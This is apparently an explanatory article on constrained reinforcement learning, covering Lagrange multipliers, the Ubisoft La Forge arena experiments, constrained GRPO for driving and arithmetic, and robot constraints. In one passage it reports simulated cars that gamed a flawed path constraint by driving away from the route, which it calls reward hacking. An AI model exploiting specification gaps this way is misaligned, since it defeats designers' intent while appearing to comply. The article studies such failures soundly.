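This is the penalised reward from the arena, with multipliers in place of hand-picked weights, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train on it. For any fixed multipliers, the highest value of $\mathcal{L}$ is at least as high as the best feasible return, because the extra terms never count against a feasible policy. For the two routes, with the lava rate as the cost, that value is

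$$\max(10-0.2\lambda,\;6)+0.01\lambda$$

The dual function is 8.1 at $\lambda$ = 10, 6.2 at $\lambda$ = 20 and 6.3 at $\lambda$ = 30. Its lowest value, 6.2, equals the return of the best feasible policy, so the *duality gap*, the difference between the two, is zero.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) that this holds generally if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy keeps every cost strictly below its limit. The proof uses the fact that, for any two policies, a third has state-action frequencies halfway between theirs, so its return and costs are also halfway between. The curve of best return against permitted cost is therefore concave.

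In other areas of machine learning, weights fail because of dents in the trade-off curve. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ below some level between 0 and 1. Whatever the weight, minimising the weighted sum of $\cos x$ and $\sin x$ gives one of the two ends of the range, but the solution to the constrained problem is in between.

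The theorem covers all policies, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues show that the duality gap is small if the network can closely approximate any policy. If its action probabilities are off by at most $\epsilon$ in total, the resulting frequencies are off by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\epsilon$ at a discount factor of 0.99. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a counterexample showing that the gap can also reappear when the designer is unsure how the environment works and wants the limits to hold in the worst case.

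To find the multipliers, the algorithm measures the cost of the current policy and applies

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\left(0,\;\lambda_k+\eta\left(J_{C_k}(\pi)-d_k\right)\right)$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The weight on a constraint rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls while the policy has room to spare. Roy and colleagues also rescale the multipliers to stop them from growing without bound.

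At the best multiplier, the constrained problem becomes a weighted one. The main practical benefits of constraints are therefore that training finds the weight automatically and the designer chooses a threshold with a clear meaning. Paternain and colleagues note that varying the thresholds gives the same set of best trade-offs as varying the weights. They consider thresholds often much simpler to specify, but this is a judgement about designers that their theorem does not address.

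A fixed weight can also work well. Suppose a third route has a return of 7 and spends 1% of its steps in lava. Any weight between about 16 and 100 makes this route the best choice. A designer who roughly knows the scale might find such a weight on the first or second attempt.

### Why the policy may keep switching

With only routes A and B, the best multiplier is 20, but with 20 as the weight, A, B and every mixture of the two score the same. The weight alone doesn't specify that the agent should take A 5% of the time. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* calls the belief that it does the "scalarization fallacy".

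Suppose the update rule starts with a multiplier of 0 and uses a step size of 10, and the agent fully adapts to each new multiplier, choosing B when there is a tie. The agent first takes A, whose lava rate exceeds the limit by 0.19, so the multiplier rises by 1.9 per round. After 11 rounds it reaches 20.9, and the agent switches to B. B's lava rate is 0.01 below the limit, so the multiplier then falls by 0.1 per round. When it reaches 19.9, the agent takes A for one round, which raises the multiplier to 21.8. The agent then takes B for 19 rounds before returning to A.

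The agent takes A in one round out of twenty, which is the right proportion, but no single round produces the right policy. If a developer stops training at the wrong moment, the character will spend 20% of its time in lava.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same switching in a small monitoring task. An agent has to spend at least a third of its time at each of two sites, and as much of the rest as possible at a third place between them. If both sites have a weight of 1, every policy scores the same. With any other fixed weights, the best policy spends too little time at one site or both. They also tried an algorithm that adjusts the policy gradually instead of letting it adapt fully to each weight. This algorithm also switched, and it fell further short of the required times along the way because the agent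 had to relearn its behaviour after each change.

One remedy is to keep updating the multipliers after training. The agent receives their current values as part of its state and learns a suitable behaviour for every value. If it has to visit several sites and falls behind at one, that site's multiplier rises and the agent goes back there. The agent then provably meets the limits in the long run, with a return close to the best possible. Another remedy is to save the policies from every training round and pick one at random for each episode, but storing that many neural networks is usually impractical.

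The relative speed of the policy and multiplier updates also matters. In a simple simulation in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, only the one updated more slowly converged to its best value. According to the post, most published methods update the multiplier slowly and the policy quickly, which is the opposite of what someone who wants a finished policy needs. Either way, a developer needs to measure the final policy against the limit.

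### Which limits suit forbidden acts

An average limit allows some of the behaviour it restricts. Under the 1% limit, the character still goes through the lava in one episode in twenty and spends a fifth of that episode's steps there. It would also meet the limit if it touched the lava in 1% of the steps of every episode.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways to write a safety constraint. Even in the two-route example, four basic kinds of limit lead to different policies or allow different accidents. The table assumes that each route takes 100 steps, so route A has 20 lava steps.

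| Kind of limit | Example | Largest share of episodes on A | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | At most 1% of steps in lava, averaged over all episodes | 5% | 6.2 |
| Probabilistic | At most a 1% chance of touching lava during an episode | 1% | 6.04 |
| Per-episode | At most 1% of steps in lava in every single episode | 0 | 6 |
| Per-step | No step in lava, ever | 0 | 6 |

The per-episode and per-step limits give the same result here, but a route with a single lava step would meet the per-episode limit and break the per-step one. A per-step limit can also apply to a quantity such as speed, and its threshold can change along the route, as speed limits do on a road.

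An average limit suits behaviour whose overall frequency matters, such as looking at a marker 90% of the time. A per-episode limit suits a budget, such as the energy available for one trip. If a single occurrence does serious harm, the designer needs a probabilistic or per-step limit. A probabilistic limit is more realistic when outcomes are partly random, because a robot that sometimes slips can't be guaranteed never to fall.

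Standard constrained algorithms work with averages, so designers often approximate a probabilistic limit with an average one. Wachi and colleagues describe a safe way to do this, based on the inequality

$$\Pr(\text{at least one lava step})\le \mathbb{E}[\text{number of lava steps}]$$

If the expected number of lava steps per episode is at most 0.01, the chance of touching lava is at most 1%. But the limit of 0.01 can be much too strict. Each trip along A has 20 lava steps, so the character could take A only once in 2,000 episodes, whereas the probabilistic limit allows once in 100. The 1% average limit allows one expected lava step per episode, so the inequality gives no useful bound on the chance of touching lava. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) likewise notes that being safe on average over time is necessary but not sufficient for staying safe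 throughout, and tightens the average limit to compensate.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains directly on the probabilistic limit. The method scores each whole episode as safe or unsafe. At every update, it considers the policy changes that should keep the chance of an unsafe episode within bounds, and picks the one closest to the change that would raise the return fastest. With high probability, a policy that starts out safe stays close to the limit throughout training. How close depends on the number of trial episodes and on errors in the estimates. The researchers acknowledge that their practical version does not meet all the assumptions behind this guarantee.

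Safety during training is a separate requirement. In the worked example, the character spent the first 11 rounds on route A while the multiplier rose. This is harmless in a video game but could destroy a robot. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore studies limits that must hold with probability 1 even while the agent learns, in applications such as planetary exploration and healthcare.

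Setting the threshold of an average limit to zero turns it into a prohibition, because costs can't be negative and an average of zero means the act never happens. But no policy can then stay strictly below the limit, so the theorem of Paternain and colleagues no longer applies. The multiplier also never comes down, because the cost can't fall below the threshold. If the policy gives every action some probability, the character will occasionally commit the forbidden act, and the penalty will keep growing until standing still looks better than trying to reach the tile.

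When an act must never happen, a constraint is safer than a learned weight. The designer can remove the action, as the fusion researchers did with the misused coils, or add a runtime shield, a program that blocks forbidden actions before the agent carries them out.

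## The experiment behind the claim that constraints save work

Once a designer sets a threshold, training can in principle find the matching weight without help. Roy and colleagues tested whether this works for video-game characters that must follow several rules at once. Roy and Girgis did the research as interns at La Forge, a lab owned by the game publisher Ubisoft.

In an August 2022 blog post, Roy and colleagues give two examples of the problem they wanted to solve. One character learned to cross a complex map, but it jumped unnecessarily and kept swinging its view around. Another, trained to play the fighting game *For Honor*, learned to run away so that it could ambush its opponent. This worked because the computer-controlled opponent had a weakness, but the designer did not want the character to fight that way.

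### The argument in outline

The argument for constraints has four premises:

1. Characters in commercial games have to meet several requirements besides their main task.
2. Designers who turn these requirements into penalties have to find the weights by trial and error, and every trial takes a full training run.
3. The more requirements there are, the smaller the share of weight combinations that work.
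4. If each requirement limits how often a detectable behaviour occurs, the designer can state the limit directly, and one training run can find the weights for many requirements at once.

Roy and colleagues conclude that constraints have "the potential to significantly reduce the amount of work" that goes into specifying rewards in applied projects. In their blog post, they make the stronger claim that the approach can "dramatically reduce the necessary amount of effort, compute and time".

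Surveys and interviews already show that designers tune weights by trial and error. The experiments tested how quickly this tuning gets harder as requirements are added, and whether constraints avoid the difficulty.

### 399 training runs

Roy and colleagues searched for weights in the arena with the green tile. The character had to look at a marker at least 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. The researchers added a penalty for violating each requirement and tried seven weights for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. They trained one agent on each combination of weights for 3 million steps, then tested it on 1,000 episodes.

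| Requirements | Training runs | Total steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | 21 million | All met the requirement, and many also did well at the main task |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 147 million | Two met both requirements and did well at the main task |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 1.03 billion | None met all three and reached the tile reliably |

It was easy to get the agent to look at the marker because doing so hardly interferes with walking to the tile. Any weight on looking at the marker made the agent do it often enough, and weights from 0.1 to 2 also left the agent good at navigation.

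Lava is often in the way, so the second penalty was much harder to set. Most of the 49 agents either broke a limit or did poorly at reaching the tile. The two successful pairs of weights were 0.10 with 2.0 and 0.25 with 1.0. The ratio between the weights is 20 in the first pair and 4 in the second, so a designer who had found one pair could not have used its ratio to guess the other.

Each new requirement also multiplies the number of combinations by seven. Roy and colleagues did not attempt a search over five penalties, which would have taken 16,807 runs and about 50 billion steps.

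### Costs that count occurrences

Replacing penalties with constraints does not always make the designer's job easier, because thresholds can be as hard to choose as weights. If the cost of lava were a damage score that depended on depth and temperature, few designers could say whether the limit should be 5 or 500. Roy and colleagues mention an earlier study of simulated robots in which the researchers first had to train an agent without constraints to see what range of costs was normal.

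They avoid this by allowing only *indicator costs*, which are 1 on a step where a named behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. The average cost per step is then the share of steps on which the behaviour occurs. In the arena, training calculates this average from the latest 2,000 steps. If the character was in lava on 50 of them, the average is 2.5%, which is above the 1% limit, so the weight on lava goes up. The designer needs to know only how often the behaviour is acceptable.

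This average counts every step equally, although the formal constrained problem uses discounted sums. The networks that predict future costs still discount them, so near-term costs affect the policy most. The weights, however, depend on the undiscounted frequency, which is what the designer specified.

The designer can also require a behaviour instead of limiting it, by replacing the indicator $I$ with $1-I$ and still setting an upper limit. For example, looking at the marker at least 90% of the time is the same as looking away at most 10% of the time.

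A designer writing the reward function by hand might have given a bonus for looking at the marker, which would reward delay just as a bonus for standing on safe ground does. Suppose the bonus is 0.2 per step and the discount factor is 0.9. A character that stands still and looks at the marker forever earns a discounted total of 2.0. One that walks to a tile 20 steps away while facing the marker earns only 1.88, including 0.12 for arriving. If the designer instead subtracts 0.2 for each step spent looking away, neither character is penalised, so the one that reaches the tile scores higher.

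Indicator costs avoid this trap because they are always penalties. They still create the opposite incentive, to end the episode early. This is harmless in the arena, where the agent can end an episode early only by reaching the tile. In a game where characters can die, an agent might learn to get itself killed.

### How the weights change during training

The agents learn with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm in which one neural network chooses actions and others, called critics, predict future rewards. Roy and colleagues use one critic for the main reward and a separate one for each cost. If a single critic predicted the weighted total, its predictions would become wrong whenever a weight changed. Separate critics need updating only when the agent's behaviour changes.

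In the arena, training updates the policy every 200 steps and the weights every 2,000. A run of 10 million steps therefore adjusts the weights about 5,000 times, whereas each run in the penalty search kept them fixed. The agent also receives its record for the current episode, such as the share of steps spent in lava so far, and can use this when choosing its next action.

A basic Lagrange multiplier has no upper limit. If the agent takes a long time to discover how to meet a constraint, the multiplier keeps rising. The changes to the neural networks then become so large that learning breaks down. Roy and colleagues prevent this by passing the multipliers through a *softmax*, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

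$$\lambda_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{a_0}+\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}}$$

Here training raises the number $z_k$ while constraint $k$ is violated, and $a_0$ is the corresponding number for the main reward. The main reward gets the remaining share, $\lambda_0$.

For example, with three constraints and all the numbers at 0, the main reward and each constraint have a weight of 0.25. If the number for lava rises to 5, its weight becomes 0.98 and the others each drop to about 0.007. If it rises to 10, its weight is still just below 1. A constraint that is hard to satisfy can therefore dominate training, but it can't make the updates grow without limit.

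To show the difference, the researchers trained the agent for 7.5 million steps under an impossible constraint, that the character must never touch the ground, and then for 2.5 million steps under one it could meet. With ordinary multipliers, the constraint's weight grew throughout the impossible phase, the critics' errors grew very large and the agent's performance collapsed. With normalised multipliers, the weight and the errors stayed within bounds. The test is artificial, but a designer could easily set an impossible limit by mistake. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) later used the same normalisation.

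### Five rules and a character that stands still

For the main experiments, Roy and colleagues added two more limits, on time off the ground and on speed. They also tested the method on a larger map called OpenWorld, with the following thresholds:

| Behaviour | Arena | OpenWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Looking away from the marker | At most 10% of steps | At most 10% of steps |
| Off the ground | At most 40% | At most 40% |
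| In lava | At most 1% | At most 0.1% |
| Below the minimum energy level | At most 1% | At most 1% |
| Faster than 75% of top speed | At most 1% | No limit |
| Reaching the goal | At least 99% of episodes | At least 80% of episodes |

The researchers first trained agents with one of the five behavioural limits at a time. After 3 million steps, the agents could generally reach the tile while obeying their limit. The limit on jumping barely slowed learning, while the limit on lava slowed it considerably.

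They then imposed all five limits at once and trained for 10 million steps. The agents learned to obey every limit but not to reach the tile. In most episodes, the character stayed where it was, which broke no rule as long as it stood on safe ground, faced the marker and recharged its battery.

On the project's web page, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) give two reasons for this failure. First, the limits work against each other. The character can get past lava by jumping over it, but another limit discourages jumping, and an agent that has learned not to jump takes much longer to discover that jumping is useful. Second, neural networks forget earlier learning, so as training concentrated on one limit after another, the agent never kept to all of them for long enough to start exploring the way to the tile.

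Normalisation makes matters worse, because the main reward gets only the weight the constraints leave. If the numbers for two difficult constraints have risen to 3 and everything else is at 0, the main reward has a weight of only 0.02, so the agent has little reason to move.

The researchers solved this by making success a constraint as well, requiring the character to reach the tile in at least 99% of episodes. While it falls short, the weight on success rises like any other. With this addition, the agents broke some of the limits early in training as they made progress towards the tile, and learned to respect those limits later. By the end, they met all five and reached the tile.

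However, success is a sparse signal. The main reward also includes a small shaping reward for getting closer, which is more useful to a beginner. Roy and colleagues therefore give the main reward whichever is larger, its own share or the weight on success:

$$\tilde{\lambda}_0=\max(\lambda_0,\lambda_{\text{success}})$$

They call this a *bootstrap constraint*. In the example above, if the number for success has also risen to 3, the weight on the main reward is 0.31 instead of 0.02, and the agent again has a strong incentive to approach the tile. Once it succeeds often enough, the weight on success falls. As the agent comes to meet the other limits too, the main reward's own share grows, and training goes back to maximising it.

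The four versions trained with SAC for 10 million steps compare as follows:

| Training | Obeys the five limits | Reaches the tile |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward only | No | Yes, after little training |
| Five limits | Yes | No |
| Five limits and a success constraint | Yes | Yes |
| Five limits and a bootstrap constraint | Yes | Yes, and learns much faster than with the plain success constraint |

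The last version also worked with TD3, another standard learning algorithm.

Standing still is the classic result of a penalty that is too heavy, so stating the rules directly did not prevent the most familiar failure of reward engineering. Fixing it took a new requirement and a change to the algorithm. Later designers can reuse that fix, though, and a requirement such as "reach the goal in 99% of episodes" is easy to write. With a penalised reward function, they would have to adjust the weights again.

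### The larger map

OpenWorld is much closer to a commercial game than the arena is. It has mountains, tunnels, natural bridges, buildings with several floors and 50 pads that throw the character into the air. The goal appears in a random place at the start of each episode. Agents trained for up to 50 million steps with four limits and the bootstrap constraint learned to reach the goal and keep to the limits.

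This shows that the method works on more than a toy problem, but the success constraint was looser here, at 80% of episodes instead of 99%. A game studio might not accept a character that fails on one trip in five, although such a character might be good enough for automated testing. Roy and colleagues did not search for penalty weights on this map, so the experiment does not show whether hand-written penalties would have done worse.

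According to the blog post, the method worked in OpenWorld without changes to the settings that control the multipliers, but the paper lists different settings for the two environments. The learning rate for the multipliers was 0.03 in the arena and 0.00005 in OpenWorld. For OpenWorld, the researchers also calculated the frequencies from 5,000 steps instead of 2,000 and updated the multipliers at every step instead of every 2,000 steps.

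These changes partly cancel out. With the paper's optimiser, one update moves a multiplier's number by roughly the learning rate at most. Over 2,000 steps, the number could move by about 0.03 in the arena and about 0.1 in OpenWorld, so the multipliers in OpenWorld could change about three times as fast, rather than 600 times more slowly. Still, new values were chosen for the larger map, and the paper does not report how many were tried.

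### Was the penalty search a fair rival?

In the arena experiments, a constrained agent met five requirements in one run, while hundreds of penalised agents failed to meet three. The search over three penalties used about 100 times as many steps as the one run with five constraints. But the comparison favours constraints in several ways.

The penalised agents trained for 3 million steps and the agents with five constraints for 10 million, so some of the 343 penalised agents might have succeeded with more time. However, the constrained agents also had a harder task, with two extra requirements to meet. A direct comparison would have used the same three requirements and the same number of steps for both methods, but Roy and colleagues report only constrained agents with one or five requirements in the arena.

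The standards of success also differed. The researchers trained only one agent for each combination of penalty weights, so an unlucky run could make good weights look bad. The constraint results are averages over five agents, and an average can stay within a limit even if one agent breaks it. The researchers tested each penalised agent on 1,000 episodes but each constrained agent on only 10 at a time. Ten episodes give only a rough check of a 1% limit.

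The grid was coarse, and one of the two successful pairs included 0.10, the smallest weight the researchers tried, so there may be more good combinations below that value. Real designers also don't try every combination. After seeing that any weight on the marker satisfied the first requirement, an engineer would probably have fixed that weight at a low value and moved on to the lava. Choosing the three weights one after another would take 21 runs instead of 343, though it might fail because each new penalty can undo the effect of earlier ones. Automated methods can also use earlier results to choose the next weights, and stop unpromising runs early.

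Roy and colleagues acknowledge that expertise and "other search strategies can partially alleviate this burden", but maintain that reward engineering does not scale to complex tasks. They have good evidence for this when the search is exhaustive, but they did not test whether the claim holds for methods that learn from earlier attempts, as constrained training does.

It is also unclear why all 343 runs failed. The right weights may lie between or below the points on the grid, or 3 million steps may have been too few. Or perhaps no fixed weights work reliably, as in the two-route example, where every fixed weight led to either far too much lava or none at all. Then a better search would also fail, and constraints would have a much larger advantage.

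An easy test would be to take the final weights from a successful constrained run and use them from the start to train new agents. If those agents succeeded, the constrained method would mainly be a quick way to find good weights. If they failed, changing the weights during training would matter, as with the gradually rising crash penalty that Knox and colleagues suggested for self-driving cars. Roy and colleagues do not report such a test.

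### Nobody timed the designers

Roy and colleagues conclude that constraints save work, but their experiments measured training runs. They did not ask designers to specify behaviour through both reward engineering and constraints, or record how long they themselves took to write the indicators, choose the thresholds or develop the bootstrap constraint. They write on their web page that shaping the agent's behaviour can take "just a few tries" with their method, but they don't list the tries.

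The number of training runs is a reasonable measure of delay, since a designer has to wait for each one, but a poor measure of effort. A computer can try 343 combinations unattended over a weekend, while an engineer might need a week to build a detector for one awkward behaviour.

In a 2024 doctoral thesis, Roy replies to part of this objection, conceding that constrained training takes longer because the weights have to adapt while the agent learns, but arguing that saving several rounds of design more than makes up for it. Roy gives no figures for this, but the step counts in the arena allow a rough estimate. A constrained run of 10 million steps is as long as 3.3 runs of 3 million, so it saves computing time if it replaces at least four rounds of training with penalties. The participants whom Booth and colleagues watched tried about four reward functions in an hour on a much simpler task,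 so a task with five requirements seems likely to need at least that many rounds.

### What the designer still has to do

Constraints spare the designer from choosing weights, but the designer still has to think of every requirement. The arena's five requirements were known from the start, and none of them would stop a character from running in circles around the marker or getting stuck against a wall if the designer had not anticipated that behaviour.

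Each requirement also needs a detector. Roy and colleagues say that writing one is usually straightforward and "only assumes that we can detect the behavior". In a simulated arena, a program can check the character's exact position and energy at any time. Whether a character's movements look natural is much harder to detect, and unnatural movement was the complaint about the agent that kept swinging its view around. The designer could limit how often the view changes direction, but that is only a proxy for looking natural.

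Even simple detectors can measure the wrong thing. The web page describes the second limit in the table as a rule against jumping more than 40% of the time, but the indicator in the paper counts steps on which the character is off the ground. In OpenWorld, it would presumably also count the time in the air after a jump-pad launches the character. An agent might then avoid a useful jump-pad to stay within a limit meant to prevent needless jumping.

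A follow-up project at La Forge shows how an agent can exploit such a gap. Brodeur's *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and self driving cars* describes an internship spent applying the same framework to vehicles in a video game. The cars had to follow a randomly generated path at a given speed. One constraint limited how often a car was off the path, and two more limited how often it was above or below the target speed.

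A few hours into training, the cars were turning round at the start and driving away from the path at the correct speed until the episode ended. The detector measured only how far a car was to the left or right of the path, so a car driving straight back from the starting point counted as on it. The cars met all the constraints, and Brodeur calls their behaviour optimal for the rules they had. This is reward hacking, except that the flaw was in a constraint rather than the reward function.

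Brodeur added one more constraint, which required the cars to make progress along the path. After about 20 hours of training, they drove as intended. Cars that started facing the wrong way even learned to turn round, although no rule covered this.

The project therefore went through the usual loop of training, watching and correcting. But Brodeur made the correction by adding a rule, and did not have to rebalance it by hand against the other constraints, as designers often must after adding a penalty to a weighted sum. This may be the most useful way constraints save work when designers discover requirements during a project.

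Brodeur also says that tuning a reward function for such a task can take days or even weeks, and that one at Ubisoft was almost 400 lines long. However, the project did not compare its approach with a hand-tuned reward function for the same cars.

A car is practically never at exactly the target speed, so a rule that required it would be impossible to meet. If driving too fast and driving too slowly have separate limits, the permitted shares of time must add up to at least 100%, because the car is always doing one or the other. A limit of 55% on each would be feasible, but a car that drove much too fast for half the trip and much too slowly for the other half would also satisfy both. An indicator records whether a car is too fast but not by how much, so it is better suited to behaviour that either occurs or doesn't than to quantities such as speed.

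### Settings that replace the weights

The multipliers have their own settings. Roy and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that frequent updates based on a large sample of older behaviour made the multipliers overshoot and kept them from settling. Waiting for fresh data before every policy update would have made training much slower, so they chose update intervals that were a good compromise.

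Other researchers report similar difficulties with ordinary multipliers. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a page from the manual of a software library for constrained reinforcement learning, warns that users often have to set the initial multiplier and its learning rate by hand, and that results are sensitive to both. If either is too large, the agent may earn little reward; otherwise, it may violate the constraints.

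*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still required a search over penalty weights. Its multiplier adjusts itself from one episode to the next but needs an upper bound. To choose that bound, the researchers tried eight fixed weights, from 0.3 to 1,000, in each of five environments. The bounds they chose ranged from 1 to 30. The search took little compute because they tried the weights on agents that had already been trained.

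Normalisation removes the need for such a bound, and a learning rate is probably easier to set than five weights that affect each other. All the multipliers share one learning rate, so the number of settings does not grow with each requirement. If the same settings worked from one game to the next, a studio would have to find them only once. It is unclear whether they would, because the settings for the arena and OpenWorld were different.

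### Constraints as the default

Roy's thesis recommends constraints as the default way to specify rewards, partly because a problem without constraints is ordinary reinforcement learning. Some aspects of behaviour may not fit an indicator, the thesis acknowledges, but in practice indicators captured very diverse requirements. It also argues that spelling out each requirement makes designers more thorough, which reduces the risk of exploitation. The runaway cars show that this is not always enough, although their designer noticed the fault within hours.

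Roy's thesis is more cautious about the general problem of specifying behaviour. Roy gives the example of an agent that should play a game "in an entertaining manner". Nobody can measure entertainment directly, and people disagree about what is entertaining, so a designer has to replace it with things a program can count. Roy compares the result to tax law, where people and companies find loopholes however detailed the rules become. Agents exploit the gap between the goal and its substitutes, which exists whether the designer writes the substitutes as rewards or as constraints.

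## Later trials of constraints in driving, robots and language models

The researchers who proposed the claim ran the first tests of it, in game environments. Other researchers have since used constraints to train driving models, walking robots and language models. Most measured how well the finished agent behaved, and only one team counted how many attempts it took to write the specification.

### Combining rewards without distorting the weights

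Girgis, one of the two interns who worked on the arena experiments, adapted the method to large models in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. The designer still names each behaviour and sets how often it may occur, and training adjusts the multipliers.

The learning algorithm is different. The arena's agents relied on critics to predict future rewards, but for a model with billions of parameters a critic is expensive to train. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a common method for training language models, needs none. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, and each answer gets an *advantage*, which is its distance from the group's average reward in standard deviations:

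$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative ones less likely.

With constraints, each answer has a reward and several costs. Girgis and colleagues prove that combining these into one score, with the current multipliers as weights, and then normalising that score distorts the multipliers.

In an invented example, a driving model proposes four plans for the same scene, and the multipliers are 0.2 for progress and 0.8 for staying on the road.

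| Plan | Progress (metres) | Leaves the road | Advantage if combined first | Advantage if normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, on the road | 10 | 0 | 1.30 | 1.0 |
| Slow, on the road | 0 | 0 | −0.56 | 0.6 |
| Fast, off the road | 10 | 1 | 0.56 | −0.6 |
| Slow, off the road | 0 | 1 | −1.30 | −1.0 |

If the scores are combined first, training encourages the model to drive fast off the road and discourages it from driving slowly on the road, although the constraint has four times the weight of progress. The cause is the difference in spread. Progress has a standard deviation of 5 and leaving the road one of 0.5, so progress contributes 0.2 × 5 = 1 to the combined score and the constraint only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. In general, the weight that a component really has is

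$$\tilde\lambda_k=\lambda_k\,\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_S}$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the component's standard deviation within the group and $\sigma_S$ that of the combined score. Since $\sigma_S$ depends on all the multipliers, raising one of them also changes the real weight of every other component.

Measuring progress in different units would correct the weighting for this group of plans but not for the next, because the spreads vary between prompts and change as the model learns. The distortion can also give the constraint too much weight. If all four plans made equal progress, only the constraint would distinguish them, and dividing by the standard deviation would give it a real weight of 1, however small its multiplier.

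This probably explains a result from Girgis and colleagues, who tried fixed weights in a small grid with a goal and some lava. When they combined the scores first, a lava weight of 0.01 was enough to make the agent avoid lava almost completely.

They fix this by normalising the reward and each cost separately before combining them, as in the last column of the table. They tested the fix on the grid with adjustable multipliers and limits of 1% on lava and on low battery. Both rates rose towards their limits, and training was steadier than when combining before normalising, which pushed both rates to nearly zero early on and kept them there.

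Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that, with this repair, training no longer optimises exactly the original Lagrangian, so the theorem of Paternain and colleagues does not automatically apply. The model also learns nothing about a rule from a group in which every answer breaks it, because all the answers have the same cost.

### Driving scores

The main test used NAVSIM-v2, a driving benchmark built from recorded traffic. A vision-language model with 3 billion parameters had already learned from human drivers to write the car's path for the next four seconds as text. Girgis and colleagues trained it further by reinforcement learning on about 11,000 scenes.

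The benchmark scores a scene zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, goes the wrong way or ignores a traffic light. Otherwise the score is a weighted average of measures such as progress and comfort. The researchers used that average as the main reward and required the model to satisfy each of the first three rules 99% of the time. They left out the traffic light rule because the model almost always obeyed it.

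Stage 1 of the test uses real scenes. Stage 2 uses synthetic ones in which the car starts slightly out of position and has to correct itself.

| Training | Stage 1 score | Stage 2 score | On drivable area, stage 1 | Progress, stage 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.651 | 0.444 | 0.789 | 0.836 |
| GRPO, benchmark score as reward | 0.612 | 0.381 | 0.800 | 0.944 |
| GRPO, best hand-set weights | 0.623 | 0.385 | 0.765 | 0.890 |
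| Constrained GRPO, combined first | 0.743 | 0.436 | 0.887 | 0.868 |
| Constrained GRPO, normalised first | 0.774 | 0.516 | 0.928 | 0.796 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737 | 0.536 | 0.891 | 0.721 |

Reinforcement learning with hand-set weights made the model worse than it had been after imitation. It drove further and left the drivable area more often. All three constrained methods improved on imitation in stage 1. Unlike fixed weights, the adjustable multipliers also changed during training. About 2,500 steps in, when the model was staying on the drivable area but colliding more often, they shifted weight from the drivable-area rule to the collision rule.

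The hand-set weights were a weak baseline, however, because Girgis and colleagues tried only two sets. One used equal weights, and the other put 0.8 on the drivable area, where the imitation model was weakest, and divided the rest among the other terms. An engineer who saw these results would have adjusted the weights and tried again. Each further attempt would have taken nearly 20 hours on eight graphics processors, so avoiding even a few would be useful, but the experiment doesn't show how many attempts it would have taken to find good weights.

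The constrained model also missed its target, leaving the drivable area in about 7% of the stage 1 scenes, where the specification allowed 1%, and in 17% of the stage 2 scenes. Training enforces a limit only on the training scenes, and the test scenes were deliberately harder. The model also made less progress than before.

PPO-Lagrangian, an older method that combines ordinary Lagrange multipliers with a critic, scored 0.02 higher than the new algorithm in stage 2. The results give one figure per method without a range, so the difference may be due to chance. Either way, using constraints contributed much more to the advantage over hand-set weights than the new algorithm did.

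### Arithmetic and human feedback

The second test was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that leading models solved long ago but small ones still get wrong. Girgis and colleagues rewarded short answers and treated correctness and two formatting rules as constraints. Making success a constraint had also solved the problem of the character that stood still in the arena.

| Model size (parameters) | Required correctness | Constrained GRPO | GDPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
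|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 71.2% | 62.9% | 60.4% |
| 3 billion | 90% | 80.2% | 77.0% | 64.2% |
| 7 billion | 95% | 88.7% | 76.8% | 89.1% |

GDPO also normalises each reward separately but does not learn multipliers. With the largest model, its answers were about half as long as those of constrained GRPO (127 tokens against 257), but more of them were wrong. Other reward weights might have brought its balance of brevity and accuracy closer to that of constrained GRPO.

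All the models met the correctness requirement on the training problems but missed it on the test problems. The researchers had set the requirement separately for each model size, because a small model can't reach 95%. They warn that a single impossible constraint can stall progress on all the others, so the designer still has to know what the model can achieve.

Constraints in language-model training are older than this work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained on the reward model's scores. In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues set thresholds on the separate parts of such a reward and used adjustable multipliers to stop the language model from over-optimising any one of them. That year, Dai and colleagues also proposed Safe RLHF, which maximises helpfulness subject to limits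 on safety-related costs.

In 2025, other researchers extended the approach to models that handle images and to models that control robots. GDPO, from 2026, uses part of the idea by counting some rewards only after another score has passed a minimum. When the cost comes from a model trained on human ratings, a 1% limit applies to that model's estimates, which can be wrong.

### Replacing penalties in walking robots

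Reward functions for walking robots have many terms because the robot must follow speed commands without falling, slipping, overloading its motors or moving oddly. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) list earlier controllers with 6 to 14 reward terms. They used three terms, for following commands, low motor torque and smooth movement, and turned the other requirements into 11 constraints. These limit either how often an event occurs, such as a joint leaving its permitted range, or an average, such as the speed of a foot while it touches the ground.

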